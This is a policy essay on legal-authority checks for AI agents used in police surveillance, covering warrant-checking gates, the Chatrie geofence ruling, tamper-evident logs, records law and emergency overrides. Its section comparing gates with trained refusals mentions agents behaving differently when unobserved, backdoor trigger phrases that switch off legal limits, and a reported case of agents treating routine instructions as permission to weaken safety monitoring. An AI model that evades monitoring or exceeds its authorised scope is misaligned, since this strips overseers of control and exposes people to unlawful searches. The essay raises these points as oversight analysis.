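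Most of these fields already appear in ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Interface for warrant information* (TS 103 120, 2026). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote this technical standard so that police and phone companies could exchange warrants and data requests electronically. The standard separates an authorization, which is the legal instrument, from a task, which is what the police want done under it. One authorization can cover several tasks, so software has to check each task against the authorization's limits.

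Even a simple field like the target can be ambiguous. In ETSI's example, a company may use the same number to identify one customer's personal account and a different customer's business account. The standard lets police state which kind of account they mean and when they saw the identifier in use. Its built-in data types are broad, such as "traffic data" and "content data", and ETSI expects most countries to add their own. A country that wanted a separate rule for location history would first have to define a data type for it.

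### The check, step by step

Before the agent receives any records, the gate would run a procedure like this:

```
look up the warrant number in the court's registry
look up the current law for this data type and court

if the registry or the list of laws does not respond   -> REFER
if the registry has no such warrant                    -> REFUSE
if the signature does not match the warrant            -> REFUSE
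if that court cannot issue this kind of warrant        -> REFUSE
if the court has suspended or cancelled the warrant    -> REFUSE
if today is after the expiry date                      -> REFUSE
if the phone number or data type differs               -> REFUSE
if any requested date is outside the data dates        -> REFUSE
if current law forbids this kind of warrant            -> REFUSE
if the warrant contains conditions in free text,
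   or its validity under current law is unsettled      -> REFER
if every test gave a clear answer                      -> PROCEED
otherwise                                              -> REFER
```

REFER sends the request to a human official, and the agent gets no data while it waits.

If a forger invented a warrant, the registry would have no record of it. If a forger changed one digit of the phone number on a genuine warrant, the warrant number would be real, but the signature would no longer match the contents. If the agent presented the genuine warrant on 21 October, the gate would refuse because the warrant had expired the day before.

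An agent might request records for August and September under a warrant that covers only September. The gate should refuse the whole request and report which test failed, so that the agent can ask again for September alone. If the gate quietly supplied September's records, people might not notice that the agent had asked for too much.

Under the last line of the procedure, any case its drafters did not foresee goes to a person. ETSI gives example rules for wiretaps in a fictional country, which software applies in a fixed order. A task is invalid if it has no approved authorization, expired if its end date has passed, and rejected if it seeks data outside the authorization's limits. But the last rule makes the task active "in all other cases", so a task with a problem nobody had listed would go ahead.

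Some bad warrants would pass every test. A judge may have signed one after reading false statements, or the registry may still list one that the judge has withdrawn. Someone who stole the judge's signing device could also forge a warrant.

### Signatures and access rules

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The judge's device keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a code from the warrant's contents. Anyone can use the other key, which the court publishes, to confirm that the code came from the judge's device and that not even a single character of the warrant has changed since.

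For simplicity, ETSI's worked example of signing a message uses one shared key, so anyone who can check a signature can also create one. If a court used that method for warrants, every police department that could verify a warrant could forge one. The standard also lets each country decide which parts of a record a signature must cover and how to manage the keys, so a country could adopt it and still accept a signature that did not cover the dates.

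A better feature to copy is the rule that only the receiving system can set an authorization's actual status. The sender can state only the status it wants, and the receiving system must return an error if the sender tries to set the actual one. An AI agent therefore could not approve its own request by writing "approved" in a field. The FBI's batch searches lacked this protection, as the system appears to have accepted users' statements that an attorney had approved.

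An access-control policy lists which accounts may do what with which records, and under what conditions, so it can make access to data depend on the result of the legal check. In the location example, the agent's account would normally have no access to location records. After a PROCEED result, the account would receive a credential that covers one month of records for one phone number and stops working after the download.

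An access-control policy can't replace the warrant check. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not the legal authority for the act or whether anyone validly granted it. An administrator could give an agent access to every phone record in the county, and the system would treat each download as authorized even without a warrant.

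### Writing the law itself as code

The warrant record contains the terms of one court order. The rules on when police need an order come from statutes and court rulings, so someone has to put those into code as well. Researchers at the French institute Inria created Catala, a programming language for turning law into code. Lawyers and programmers work together and put each piece of code beside the legal text it implements. They can also write a general rule and then attach exceptions, as statutes usually do.

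Catala suits taxes and benefits because those laws already specify amounts, ages and dates. A surveillance rule could have the same structure, for example that police need a warrant for location history unless the phone's owner consents. The code would be short, but someone would have to enter whether the owner had consented. A database record of a signed form would not show whether the owner, perhaps a frightened teenager in an interview room, felt free to refuse.

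Some legal standards cannot be encoded as rules. For warrants, the main one is probable cause. The Supreme Court described it in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, judged from all the circumstances. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the court wrote that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. A program could score the strength of a warrant application, but no court has set a score that would be enough.

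The gate should therefore check that a judge found probable cause, without reassessing that finding. ETSI's standard takes this approach, with an authorization record that has fields for who gave the approval, when, and on what legal basis, but none for the evidence behind it. The check is then only as good as the judge's review. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong, who calls the warrant requirement "a pretty low bar" because judges approve the overwhelming majority of applications.

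The EU's rule on live face recognition requires its use to be necessary and proportionate. Software can confirm that the police wrote something about both tests, but it can't determine whether what they wrote justifies the scan.

Legislators could replace a standard like proportionality with a numerical limit that software can check exactly, such as allowing police to request data only on phones within 150 metres of a crime during one hour. But the same circle might contain a handful of phones around a rural bank and thousands around a stadium, so the rule would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. A limit on the number of people affected would be closer to the purpose of proportionality, but nobody would know that number until the company holding the data had searched its records.

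Judges also add conditions in ordinary language. A warrant might tell officers to stop reading if the phone turns out to belong to a lawyer. ETSI's standard has a free-text field for information that fits nowhere else, but warns that computers may be unable to process the text and that using the field may slow the request down. If the gate ignored this field, it could approve a request that the judge had restricted.

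### How *Chatrie* changed the rule

The case began with the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for phones that were near a place at a particular time. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the warrant's three steps. Google first supplied anonymized data for 19 users whose phones were within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers then narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, inside and outside that radius. Finally, they narrowed it again and received the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

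On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. An appeals court panel had earlier found that there was no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared only two hours of data with Google. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a short period falls outside the amendment. Google recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, and police could pick any period from its database.

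This ruling would have required a change to a gate's code. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court had held that obtaining seven days of records from phone masts was a search, and left shorter periods undecided. A cautious programmer would have required a warrant for any period, but another might have written "if the request covers seven days or more, require a warrant" and applied the same rule to Google's data. After *Chatrie*, that rule would wrongly allow a request for one hour of location history without a warrant. The month-long request in the Alder County example would need a warrant under either rule.

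*Chatrie* did not change any statute, so a system that updated its rules only when Congress passed a law would have missed it. Someone also had to decide how far the ruling reached. It concerned Google's Location History, much of which Google has since moved onto users' devices. Macdonald notes that apps such as Instagram and Tinder can also collect location data, and police can sometimes buy it. Before a gate could handle a purchased file, a lawyer would have to decide whether to treat it like Location History data.

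The court also did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, which scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had already held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. In Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr explains that the Fifth Circuit's ruling still stands and that judges are refusing to sign such warrants because of it. He expects the Fourth Circuit to disagree with the Fifth, which could bring the issue back to the Supreme Court.

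Experts also disagree about this warrant. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) argued that the warrant's limits on time and area made the first step specific enough, but that the second step's validity was unclear. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

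A gate for federal agents would therefore need to apply different rules in different states. In Texas it should refuse a request based on a geofence warrant, even if the signature is genuine. In Virginia it should refer such a request to a lawyer until the Fourth Circuit rules. In both states it could process a valid warrant for one named phone as usual.

Geofence warrants are also hard for software to check because they can leave decisions to officers. In *Chatrie*, one warrant covered all three steps, and officers chose which phones to investigate further. A gate could confirm at each step that the warrant was still valid, but not that the officers had narrowed the list sensibly. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* describes model legislation that would require escalating judicial approval at each stage. The gate could then check for a new court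 order before the police saw more data or learned anyone's name.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would apply the statutes and court decisions in force at the time of each act. Someone would still have to read each new ruling and work out what it changes. A practical version would store each rule with its start date, the area where it applies and the name of the lawyer who approved the wording. On the day an appeals court ruled, the lawyer could update every agent that used the gate. An error would spread just as fast, so a second lawyer should first test the update on past requests.

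### A gate or a trained refusal

Language models can make much of this coding unnecessary. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan explain that early writers on AI and law assumed a machine could follow only laws that someone had translated into formal rules. Current models can work directly with vague legal language. For example, a model could read the judge's condition about lawyers' phones, check the account details and identify the number as a law firm's.

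It is hard to know whether an agent will obey the law every time. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that it obeys just as carefully when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits. A gate can also have a backdoor, but its code is short enough for an outside engineer to read line by line.

Agents may also misunderstand what they have permission to do. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could treat a detective's "get me everything on this phone" as permission to go beyond the warrant.

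Evidence on how well models judge legality is mixed and incomplete. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls judicial decision-making perhaps the most controversial legal use of language models and cites recent research on both sides, including Jonathan Choi's 2025 paper *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues instead measured whether models obeyed a rule they had already been given. A police department would need to know how often a model correctly decides whether a warrant covers a request. It could measure this by running the model on old requests that lawyers had already reviewed.

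| Problem | External gate | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forged warrant | Detects a signature that does not match | May accept a document that looks genuine |
| Condition in ordinary language | Refers the request to a person | Can read and apply it, with some errors |
| Pressure from a superior | Has no effect unless the superior can edit the rules | May cause the model to give way |
| New court ruling | Applies once someone updates the rules | Needs new instructions or further training |
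| Unforeseen situation | Refers the request to a person | Can reason about it, but may reach the wrong answer |

The two methods work best together if the model can stop a request but cannot release one that the gate has stopped. A persuasive detective could then talk the model into approving a request, but the signature and dates would still have to match. When a request is referred to a human reviewer, the model could also point the reviewer to the relevant sentence in the warrant. The main drawback is that each extra check will block some lawful requests.

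### What the errors add up to

A hypothetical example shows how many lawful requests a check could wrongly block. Suppose a police agency's AI agents make 10,000 requests and 100 of them (1%) lack legal authority. That share is close to the proportion of FBI searches for Americans that Justice Department auditors found improper. If the check catches 95% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones, it would stop 95 unlawful requests and miss 5, but it would also stop 198 of the 9,900 lawful requests.

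About two-thirds of the blocked requests would therefore be lawful, even though the check is right about 98% of the time. The proportion depends heavily on how common unlawful requests are:

| Requests lacking authority | Unlawful requests stopped | Unlawful requests missed | Lawful requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 180 | 84% |
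| 1% | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | about 200 | about 5% |

If the agency became more law-abiding, a larger share of the check's alarms would be false, and staff might press for its removal. The check would still be worth keeping if a single unlawful search could do serious harm, but the agency would need a quick way to release lawful requests it had stopped, since some might concern a missing child.

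If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would catch nearly all of the 5 missed requests but block another 194 lawful ones. In practice the mistakes would often overlap, because a false entry in the court's registry would cause errors in both checks.

Human review of blocked requests would be practical. At ten minutes each, the 293 requests would take about 49 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. But a reviewer who finds that two out of three alarms are false may start approving requests out of habit. If the reviewer wrongly released a tenth of the 95 unlawful ones that were blocked, the number of unlawful requests that got through would rise from 5 to about 15.

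## Records that show whether the check was made

A reviewer who releases unlawful requests out of habit will go unnoticed unless the system records each release. An authorization mandate must therefore also require agencies to keep evidence of every check, in a form that someone outside the agency can read. Two federal statutes govern official records, but they protect AI logs poorly and are hard to enforce against senior officials. Cryptography can expose tampering with a log if someone independent inspects it.

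### What the record has to contain

When the detective's AI agent in Alder County requests location history, the record should later show an outsider exactly what the agent requested, which warrant it presented, what the gate decided and who, if anyone, overrode it. The record should also identify the version of the rules in force, since a ruling such as *Chatrie* can change the correct decision.

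An ordinary access log shows that an account opened a file at a certain time, but not under what legal authority. An authorization log needs to record that authority and any refusals. If a detective's request fails at 10:00 and succeeds at 10:05 under another warrant number, the detective may have corrected a typing error or tried warrants until one worked.

With fewer human insiders to disclose wrongdoing, investigators would depend more on logs. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an AI system acting online may not reveal that it belongs to the government, so the victim of a hack might not know which agency to blame.

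### How the Federal Records Act treats AI logs

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Agencies can destroy these records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. In a memo that Government Executive (2026) dates to 21 August, the Archives explained how the act applies to AI.

According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. A prompt that staff save in an agency system and use for official business is probably a record, while search results that nobody acts on probably are not.

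Audit logs get less protection than a mandate would need. The guidance states that "mere retention of the audit trail within the AI system" does not make it a record, although it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency could therefore erase a log before anyone had reason to investigate. Logs of refused requests are especially likely to be lost this way, because the agency may never act on those requests. Agencies may destroy even an official record once they no longer need it, if they needed it for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations.

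The Archives wrote this guidance mainly for office work. The five common uses it lists are research, summarizing, drafting, meeting notes and revising documents, and none involves an agent acting on its own. Congress could close this gap simply, because the guidance counts a legal obligation to keep material as a reason to treat it as a record. A mandate could require agencies to keep every authorization log for at least five years, the usual time limit for federal prosecutions, much as the Senate's defence bill would require targeting records. The mandate should also stop users from switching logging off, which some AI products allow.

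### The disappearing Signal messages

In March 2025 senior officials coordinated military strikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued to preserve the messages. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the agencies' written policies were probably adequate. Staff who used outside apps for official business had to copy the messages into government systems, generally within 20 days. Boasberg noted that this requirement was the same for messages about an office party as for messages about an airstrike.

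The policies did not ensure that officials followed them, and outsiders have little legal recourse when officials don't. A private group can sue over an agency's recordkeeping policy, or over the failure of the agency's head or the Archivist to seek enforcement, but not over an employee who destroys records in violation of an adequate policy.

Enforcement instead depends on officials reporting each other. An agency head must tell the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, about any threatened or actual unlawful deletion. If the agency head does not seek to recover the records, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must notify Congress. American Oversight's *Court Orders Rubio to Refer Signalgate Record Violations to Attorney General Bondi* describes how Boasberg ordered five officials to report messages at risk to the acting Archivist, and the acting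 Archivist to refer the matter to the Attorney General. Marco Rubio was both the acting Archivist and, as Secretary of State, one of the five officials, so he had to report to himself and then ask a fellow cabinet member for enforcement. The judge found that American Oversight had not shown the court could do anything about messages already deleted.

A separate lawsuit revealed 13 more Signal groups of senior officials, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. One, which included Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, deleted its messages every eight hours. In November 2026 Jamie Raskin, the incoming Democratic chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded that five agencies preserve messages on outside apps and investigate deletions. He alleged "widespread destruction" of government records, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging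 apps like Signal is scrutinized by* (2026). The agencies did not immediately respond.

An AI system can keep records without relying on officials to copy their own messages. The gate could write to the log before it acts and refuse to act if the log is unavailable. It could also accept overrides only through its own interface, so that a supervisor could not release a search with a disappearing Signal message.

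### The challenge to the Presidential Records Act

The president's own records are covered by the Presidential Records Act of 1978, not the Federal Records Act. The 1978 law makes them public property but leaves the president in control of them while in office. The president may destroy records that lack lasting value after getting the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist notifies Congress, the president must wait 60 days but can then destroy them. The public generally gets access five years after a president leaves office, or up to twelve for some categories. Even with full compliance, outsiders might wait years to learn whether a White House AI agent had authority to act.

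On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the entire Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and wrote that the president need not follow it. The next day the White House counsel told staff to preserve their emails and other work, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action, or contained unique information. CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a press release from a watchdog group that sued, adds that staff could discard messages they considered "ministerial". An official who approved an AI override by text could therefore decide whether to keep that message.

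On 20 May, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the Justice Department's position in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). He found the act probably constitutional because Congress can make future presidential records federal property and regulate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion never addressed that power, which is a serious omission. The administration also argues that keeping so many records burdens the White House and discourages frank advice, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Bates replied that the White House had voluntarily imposed similar burdens on itself in its memo.

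His order took effect on 26 May and binds White House staff, but not President Trump or Vice President JD Vance, according to CBS News. An appeals court heard the case on 16 October. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the judges asked sceptical questions. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The Justice Department distinguishes the president's office from agencies that Congress created. If that argument prevailed, Congress could probably still require agencies to keep AI logs, but a similar rule for the White House would be in doubt.

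### A log that reveals tampering

A database administrator can often edit a log without leaving a trace. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and a hash function can reveal whether anyone has broken that rule. The function turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. In a simple design, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

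```
fingerprint 1 = H(entry 1)
fingerprint 2 = H(fingerprint 1, entry 2)
fingerprint 3 = H(fingerprint 2, entry 3)
```

If someone alters entry 1, all three fingerprints change. An agency could still recompute the whole chain, so outsiders must hold copies of the fingerprints. If the agency sent its latest fingerprint to a court every evening, any later rewriting of those entries would conflict with the court's copies. Web browsers already use a version of this idea, Certificate Transparency, which puts the certificates that identify websites in public logs. Those logs arrange fingerprints in a tree, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 fingerprints.

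A cryptographic commitment fixes a record's contents without revealing them. The agency adds a long random number to the record, publishes the fingerprint of the two together, and keeps the record and the number secret. If the agency left out the random number, a suspect could guess the contents and check each guess against the fingerprint. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

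Publishing source code does not show whether the government ran that code in a particular case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes using commitments to address this. An agency commits to its rules in advance. For each decision, it then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rules produce the announced result from the committed data, without revealing the rules or the data. An official who quietly deleted four prohibited tasks from a military gate's list would then need a new commitment, with a new date. The proof would not show whether the new list was lawful.

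### Auditing a sealed surveillance order

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies these tools to electronic surveillance orders, which American courts often seal so that suspects do not find out. In the system it describes, judges, investigators and companies publish commitments and prove that their actions are consistent. Courts can also calculate joint statistics without showing one another their individual figures. In the researchers' tests, the methods were fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

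Adapted to an AI agent, their approach could work like this if the Alder County warrant were sealed:

1. The judge signs the warrant, and the court posts a commitment to it in a public log. The public learns that the court issued an order that day, but not whom it concerns.
2. The agent requests September's location history. The gate checks the warrant and posts a commitment to its record of the request, the rules, the result and any override.
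3. The phone company confirms that the warrant matches the court's commitment. It sends the data and posts a commitment to a list of what it supplied.
4. The police and the company publish zero-knowledge proofs that all three records concern the same phone and that the dates supplied fall within the warrant.
5. When the seal ends, or earlier for an auditor with access, each party reveals its record and random number. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the log.

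| What went wrong | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the warrant's dates afterwards | The fingerprint does not match |
| Someone deleted the gate's entry | Later fingerprints conflict with the outside copies |
| A judge signed the warrant after the search and backdated it | The log has no commitment from before the search |
| The agent used a database with no gate | Nothing, unless the database's owner kept a record |
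| Police lied to the judge | Nothing, because all the records agree |

Unlogged searches would be harder if a system released data only after the log entry was made. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes such a system for encrypted messages. Police access to encrypted messages is controversial, but a phone company could apply the same sequence to ordinary location records.

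Proving what a language model did takes much more computation than proving what a short gate program did. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a method that takes under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a given output. That is slow for an agent making thousands of requests, and the proof does not show that the model read the warrant correctly. It would take less computation to commit to the model's prompts and answers and let an auditor read a sample.

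### Who could read the log

Inspectors general work inside agencies and have broad rights to see agency records. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Federal judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and fire them again. An inspector general who reported that the president's AI agents were skipping checks would have little job security.

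Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, leaving it without a quorum. One was Edward Felten, a co-author of *Accountable Algorithms*. In February Trump dismissed the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, and acting officials have filled the post since. The Government Accountability Office could also lose independence if the Senate confirms Trump's nominee from the White House budget office.

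Federal judges still have life tenure, but most see a log only if someone brings a case. The plaintiffs in the presidential records case could sue because they regularly request such records. Someone an AI agent had secretly searched might never know to sue. A court that already supervises the activity, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, could inspect logs without waiting for a lawsuit.

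Congressional committees can demand records by subpoena, though the majority party usually decides whether to use that power. Raskin will have subpoena power from January 2027. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees updates in real time or comply with subpoenas automatically. Either would stop an agency from ignoring a request, but the president might claim executive privilege, a right to withhold some internal communications.

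A mandate could also avoid relying on any one of these bodies. Cryptographers can split the key to an encrypted log so that, for example, any two of four holders can open it together. If the holders were an inspector general, a court, the Government Accountability Office and a congressional committee, a president would have to control three of them to block an audit.

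## Emergency exceptions

Most laws that require officials to get approval before acting let them act first in an emergency. A law that makes AI check for legal authority needs a similar exception, because a system that refused every request without a warrant could delay the search for a kidnapped child. But officials sometimes claim emergencies that don't exist, as the FBI did in hundreds of letters to phone companies between 2003 and 2006. The safest exception is probably a short override that a named official must sign and that ends automatically unless a judge approves it.

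American law treats emergencies in three ways. Some statutes permit a single act and set a deadline for seeking approval. The exigent circumstances doctrine lets police act without a warrant and leaves courts to decide afterwards whether the emergency was real. A declared national emergency gives the president powers that can last for years.

### Acting first and asking within a deadline

FISA lets the Attorney General authorize the FBI to tap a suspected spy's phone before getting a court order, according to govinfo's *Issuance of order*. The Attorney General must first reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General or a representative must tell a judge when the tap is authorized, and the government must apply for an order within seven days.

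The Wiretap Act (in Counsel Stack's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*) has a similar rule for ordinary criminal cases. In Britain, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister issue an urgent interception warrant before a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews it.

| Law | Who declares the emergency | Test | Deadline | If approval is refused |
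|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | Attorney General | No time to get an order; facts that would justify one | Apply within 7 days; surveillance ends then without an order | No use in any proceeding; no other use of information about Americans without consent, except for threats to life or safety |
| US Wiretap Act | Officer designated by a top Justice Department official or a chief state or local prosecutor | Danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy involving national security or organized crime; no time to get an order | Apply within 48 hours | Interception stops; contents count as illegally obtained |
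| EU AI Act, live search | Police, under national law | Justified urgency | Apply within 24 hours | Stop immediately; delete all data and results |
| EU AI Act, recorded footage (from December 2027) | Nobody | None | Apply within 48 hours | Stop immediately; delete the linked personal data |
| Massachusetts face recognition law, 2020 | Police | Reasonable belief that a substantial risk of harm requires an immediate search | None | No later approval required |
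| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Minister issuing the warrant | Urgent need | Judge decides by the third working day after issue | Warrant ends; judge may order destruction |

These deadlines measure different things. The British one applies to the judge's decision. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* limits only how long police can wait before asking for authorization, so they could keep scanning a railway station while the court considered the request, unless national law set a limit. A mandate should set deadlines for both the request and the decision. The D.C. Council's wiretap rule also sets two deadlines, but both are for the application, which officers must begin within 12 hours and complete within 72.

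In the European Commission's text, the EU rule for recorded footage does not require police to show urgency, so it is not really an emergency exception. For live searches, a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya limits the exception to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Police must also keep the search to the minimum necessary and explain why they did not ask for approval earlier.

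Some American emergency tests cover more than danger to life. OpenJurist's *18 USC 3125* sets out the emergency rule for devices that record which numbers a phone calls. The rule also covers organized crime and serious attacks on computers, and sets a 48-hour deadline.

Governments can also extend emergency deadlines. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978) gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply for a FISA order. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Britain increased its limit from three working days to nine in March 2020, when the pandemic had left too few Judicial Commissioners available. That extension ended after a year because the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* included an expiry date.

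### Emergencies that courts review afterwards

Under the exigent circumstances doctrine, police can search without a warrant when waiting for one would be dangerous or would let someone destroy evidence. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld officers' entry into a house after they saw a violent fight through a window. The search can go no further than the emergency requires. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police spent four days searching an apartment after a drug raid in which an officer was shot, and the court held that they should have obtained a warrant.

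Nobody has to declare these emergencies or report them to a judge. A court usually considers one only if prosecutors use the evidence or someone sues, so it may never review a secret search of a person whom police don't charge. The Massachusetts law improves on this slightly by making police record the facts behind an emergency search and keep the search narrow.

An external gate cannot verify a claim of exigent circumstances, because the doctrine produces no document to check. Congress or a state could let officers rely on the doctrine when they act themselves, but require a signed declaration before an AI agent helps them and court review afterward. This rule would require more than the Constitution does, as the Wiretap Act already does for phone taps.

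### Declared national emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency and use powers in more than a hundred other statutes. The president must specify which statutes he is using. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is easy. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis for more than four decades.

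Presidents can also use these powers to get around limits on spending. In February 2019 Congress gave President Trump much less than he had asked for to build a border wall. He declared a national emergency, which let his administration redirect $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

As with a proclamation under the Insurrection Act, software could confirm that a national emergency declaration exists, has not lapsed and lists the statute an official is relying on, but it could not confirm that the emergency is real. The software should treat the declaration as activating only the powers it lists. A national emergency does not by itself remove the need for a search warrant. Even after Congress declares war, FISA lets the president authorize surveillance without a court order for only 15 days.

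### The FBI's exigent letters

The best-documented misuse of an emergency claim is the FBI's use of "exigent letters" to get phone records. The FBI could demand these records without a judge by issuing a national security letter, but its own policy required four levels of approval. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its New York office instead started giving exigent letters to a phone company analyst who worked on site. In these letters, the FBI claimed an emergency and promised to serve a subpoena later, which at first it did. In 2003 the practice spread to a unit at headquarters, where employees of three phone companies worked alongside agents.

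The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General investigated and published its full findings in January 2010. It interviewed more than 100 current and former FBI employees, including 31 of the 32 people who had signed the letters, and subpoenaed the phone companies' files. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the headquarters unit had issued at least 722 letters between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena the letter mentioned.

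No supervisor or lawyer had to review the letters. Only 77 of the 722 gave a date range, so the FBI often collected more records than it would have through the normal process. Phone company employees frequently wrote the letters themselves, and one kept a shortcut to the form on his computer desktop. Some signers told investigators that they had inherited the practice or assumed someone else had approved it.

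Staff then stopped sending letters for many requests. They asked for information on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. In "sneak peeks", phone company employees described a customer's records or let agents read them on a screen.

In 2006 the FBI tried to cover past requests for records by issuing 11 retroactive national security letters, which the law did not allow. In one operation, an official refused to allow paperwork that cited an emergency, because he did not think the unit that requested the records could have believed there was one. The FBI deleted records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers listed in the exigent letters and the 11 later letters. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

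This is strong evidence of misuse because it comes from the letters themselves and interviews with nearly everyone who signed them. It does not show what share of the claimed emergencies were false. The counts are also minimums, since one supervisor estimated he had signed 50 to 60 letters but investigators found only 19 of them.

There is little public data on how often judges later refuse emergency requests. FISA requires the Attorney General to give congressional committees such figures, but mostly in secret reports. The AI Act requires the EU to publish yearly figures on decisions about live face searches, but not to separate urgent requests from ordinary ones. A low refusal rate would be weak reassurance, because it leaves out emergencies that officials never report. The exigent letters, for example, would not have been counted, because no judge saw them.

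### Why a mandate needs an exception

In 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop car park in Kansas. Her phone company took about four days to release her phone's location, and searchers then found her body within an hour. Her killer probably murdered her soon after the abduction, so releasing the location sooner might not have saved her, but it could save someone in another case. Many states have since passed laws requiring phone companies to release location data in emergencies.

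A strict gate would cause the same delay if no judge were available. It might also lead officers to switch the gate off or use a system without one, and they might not switch back after the emergency.

Some officials argue that even an exception with a deadline is too slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Surveillance Modernization Act, as Passed by the House of Representatives*, the Bush administration monitored some international communications without court orders and said FISA lacked the "speed and agility" to deal with al Qaeda. FISA already let the Attorney General start surveillance before a judge approved it, so waiting for a judge was not the main obstacle. A fairer complaint was that officials had to assemble the facts before the Attorney General could authorize a tap. AI could shorten that work considerably, which would weaken both that complaint and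 the case for giving officials a full week to apply for court approval afterwards.

### A timed override for an AI agent

Suppose a child goes missing in Alder County and police want the location of a suspect's phone at 2 a.m. The override could work like this:

1. A police lieutenant signs a declaration with a personal digital key. It identifies the child and the phone, gives the facts, and explains why police cannot wait for a judge.
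2. The gate confirms that the law allows this lieutenant to declare an emergency. It writes the declaration to the log, sends a copy to the court and starts the clock.
3. The AI agent receives the phone's location for the past six hours and live updates, but no messages and no data about other phones. The gate stores the data separately from other police records.
4. If police have not applied for a warrant by 2 p.m., the gate ends the agent's access.
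5. If no judge has approved the search within 48 hours, or a judge refuses earlier, the gate ends the agent's access and locks the data. Only the court can then open or delete it.

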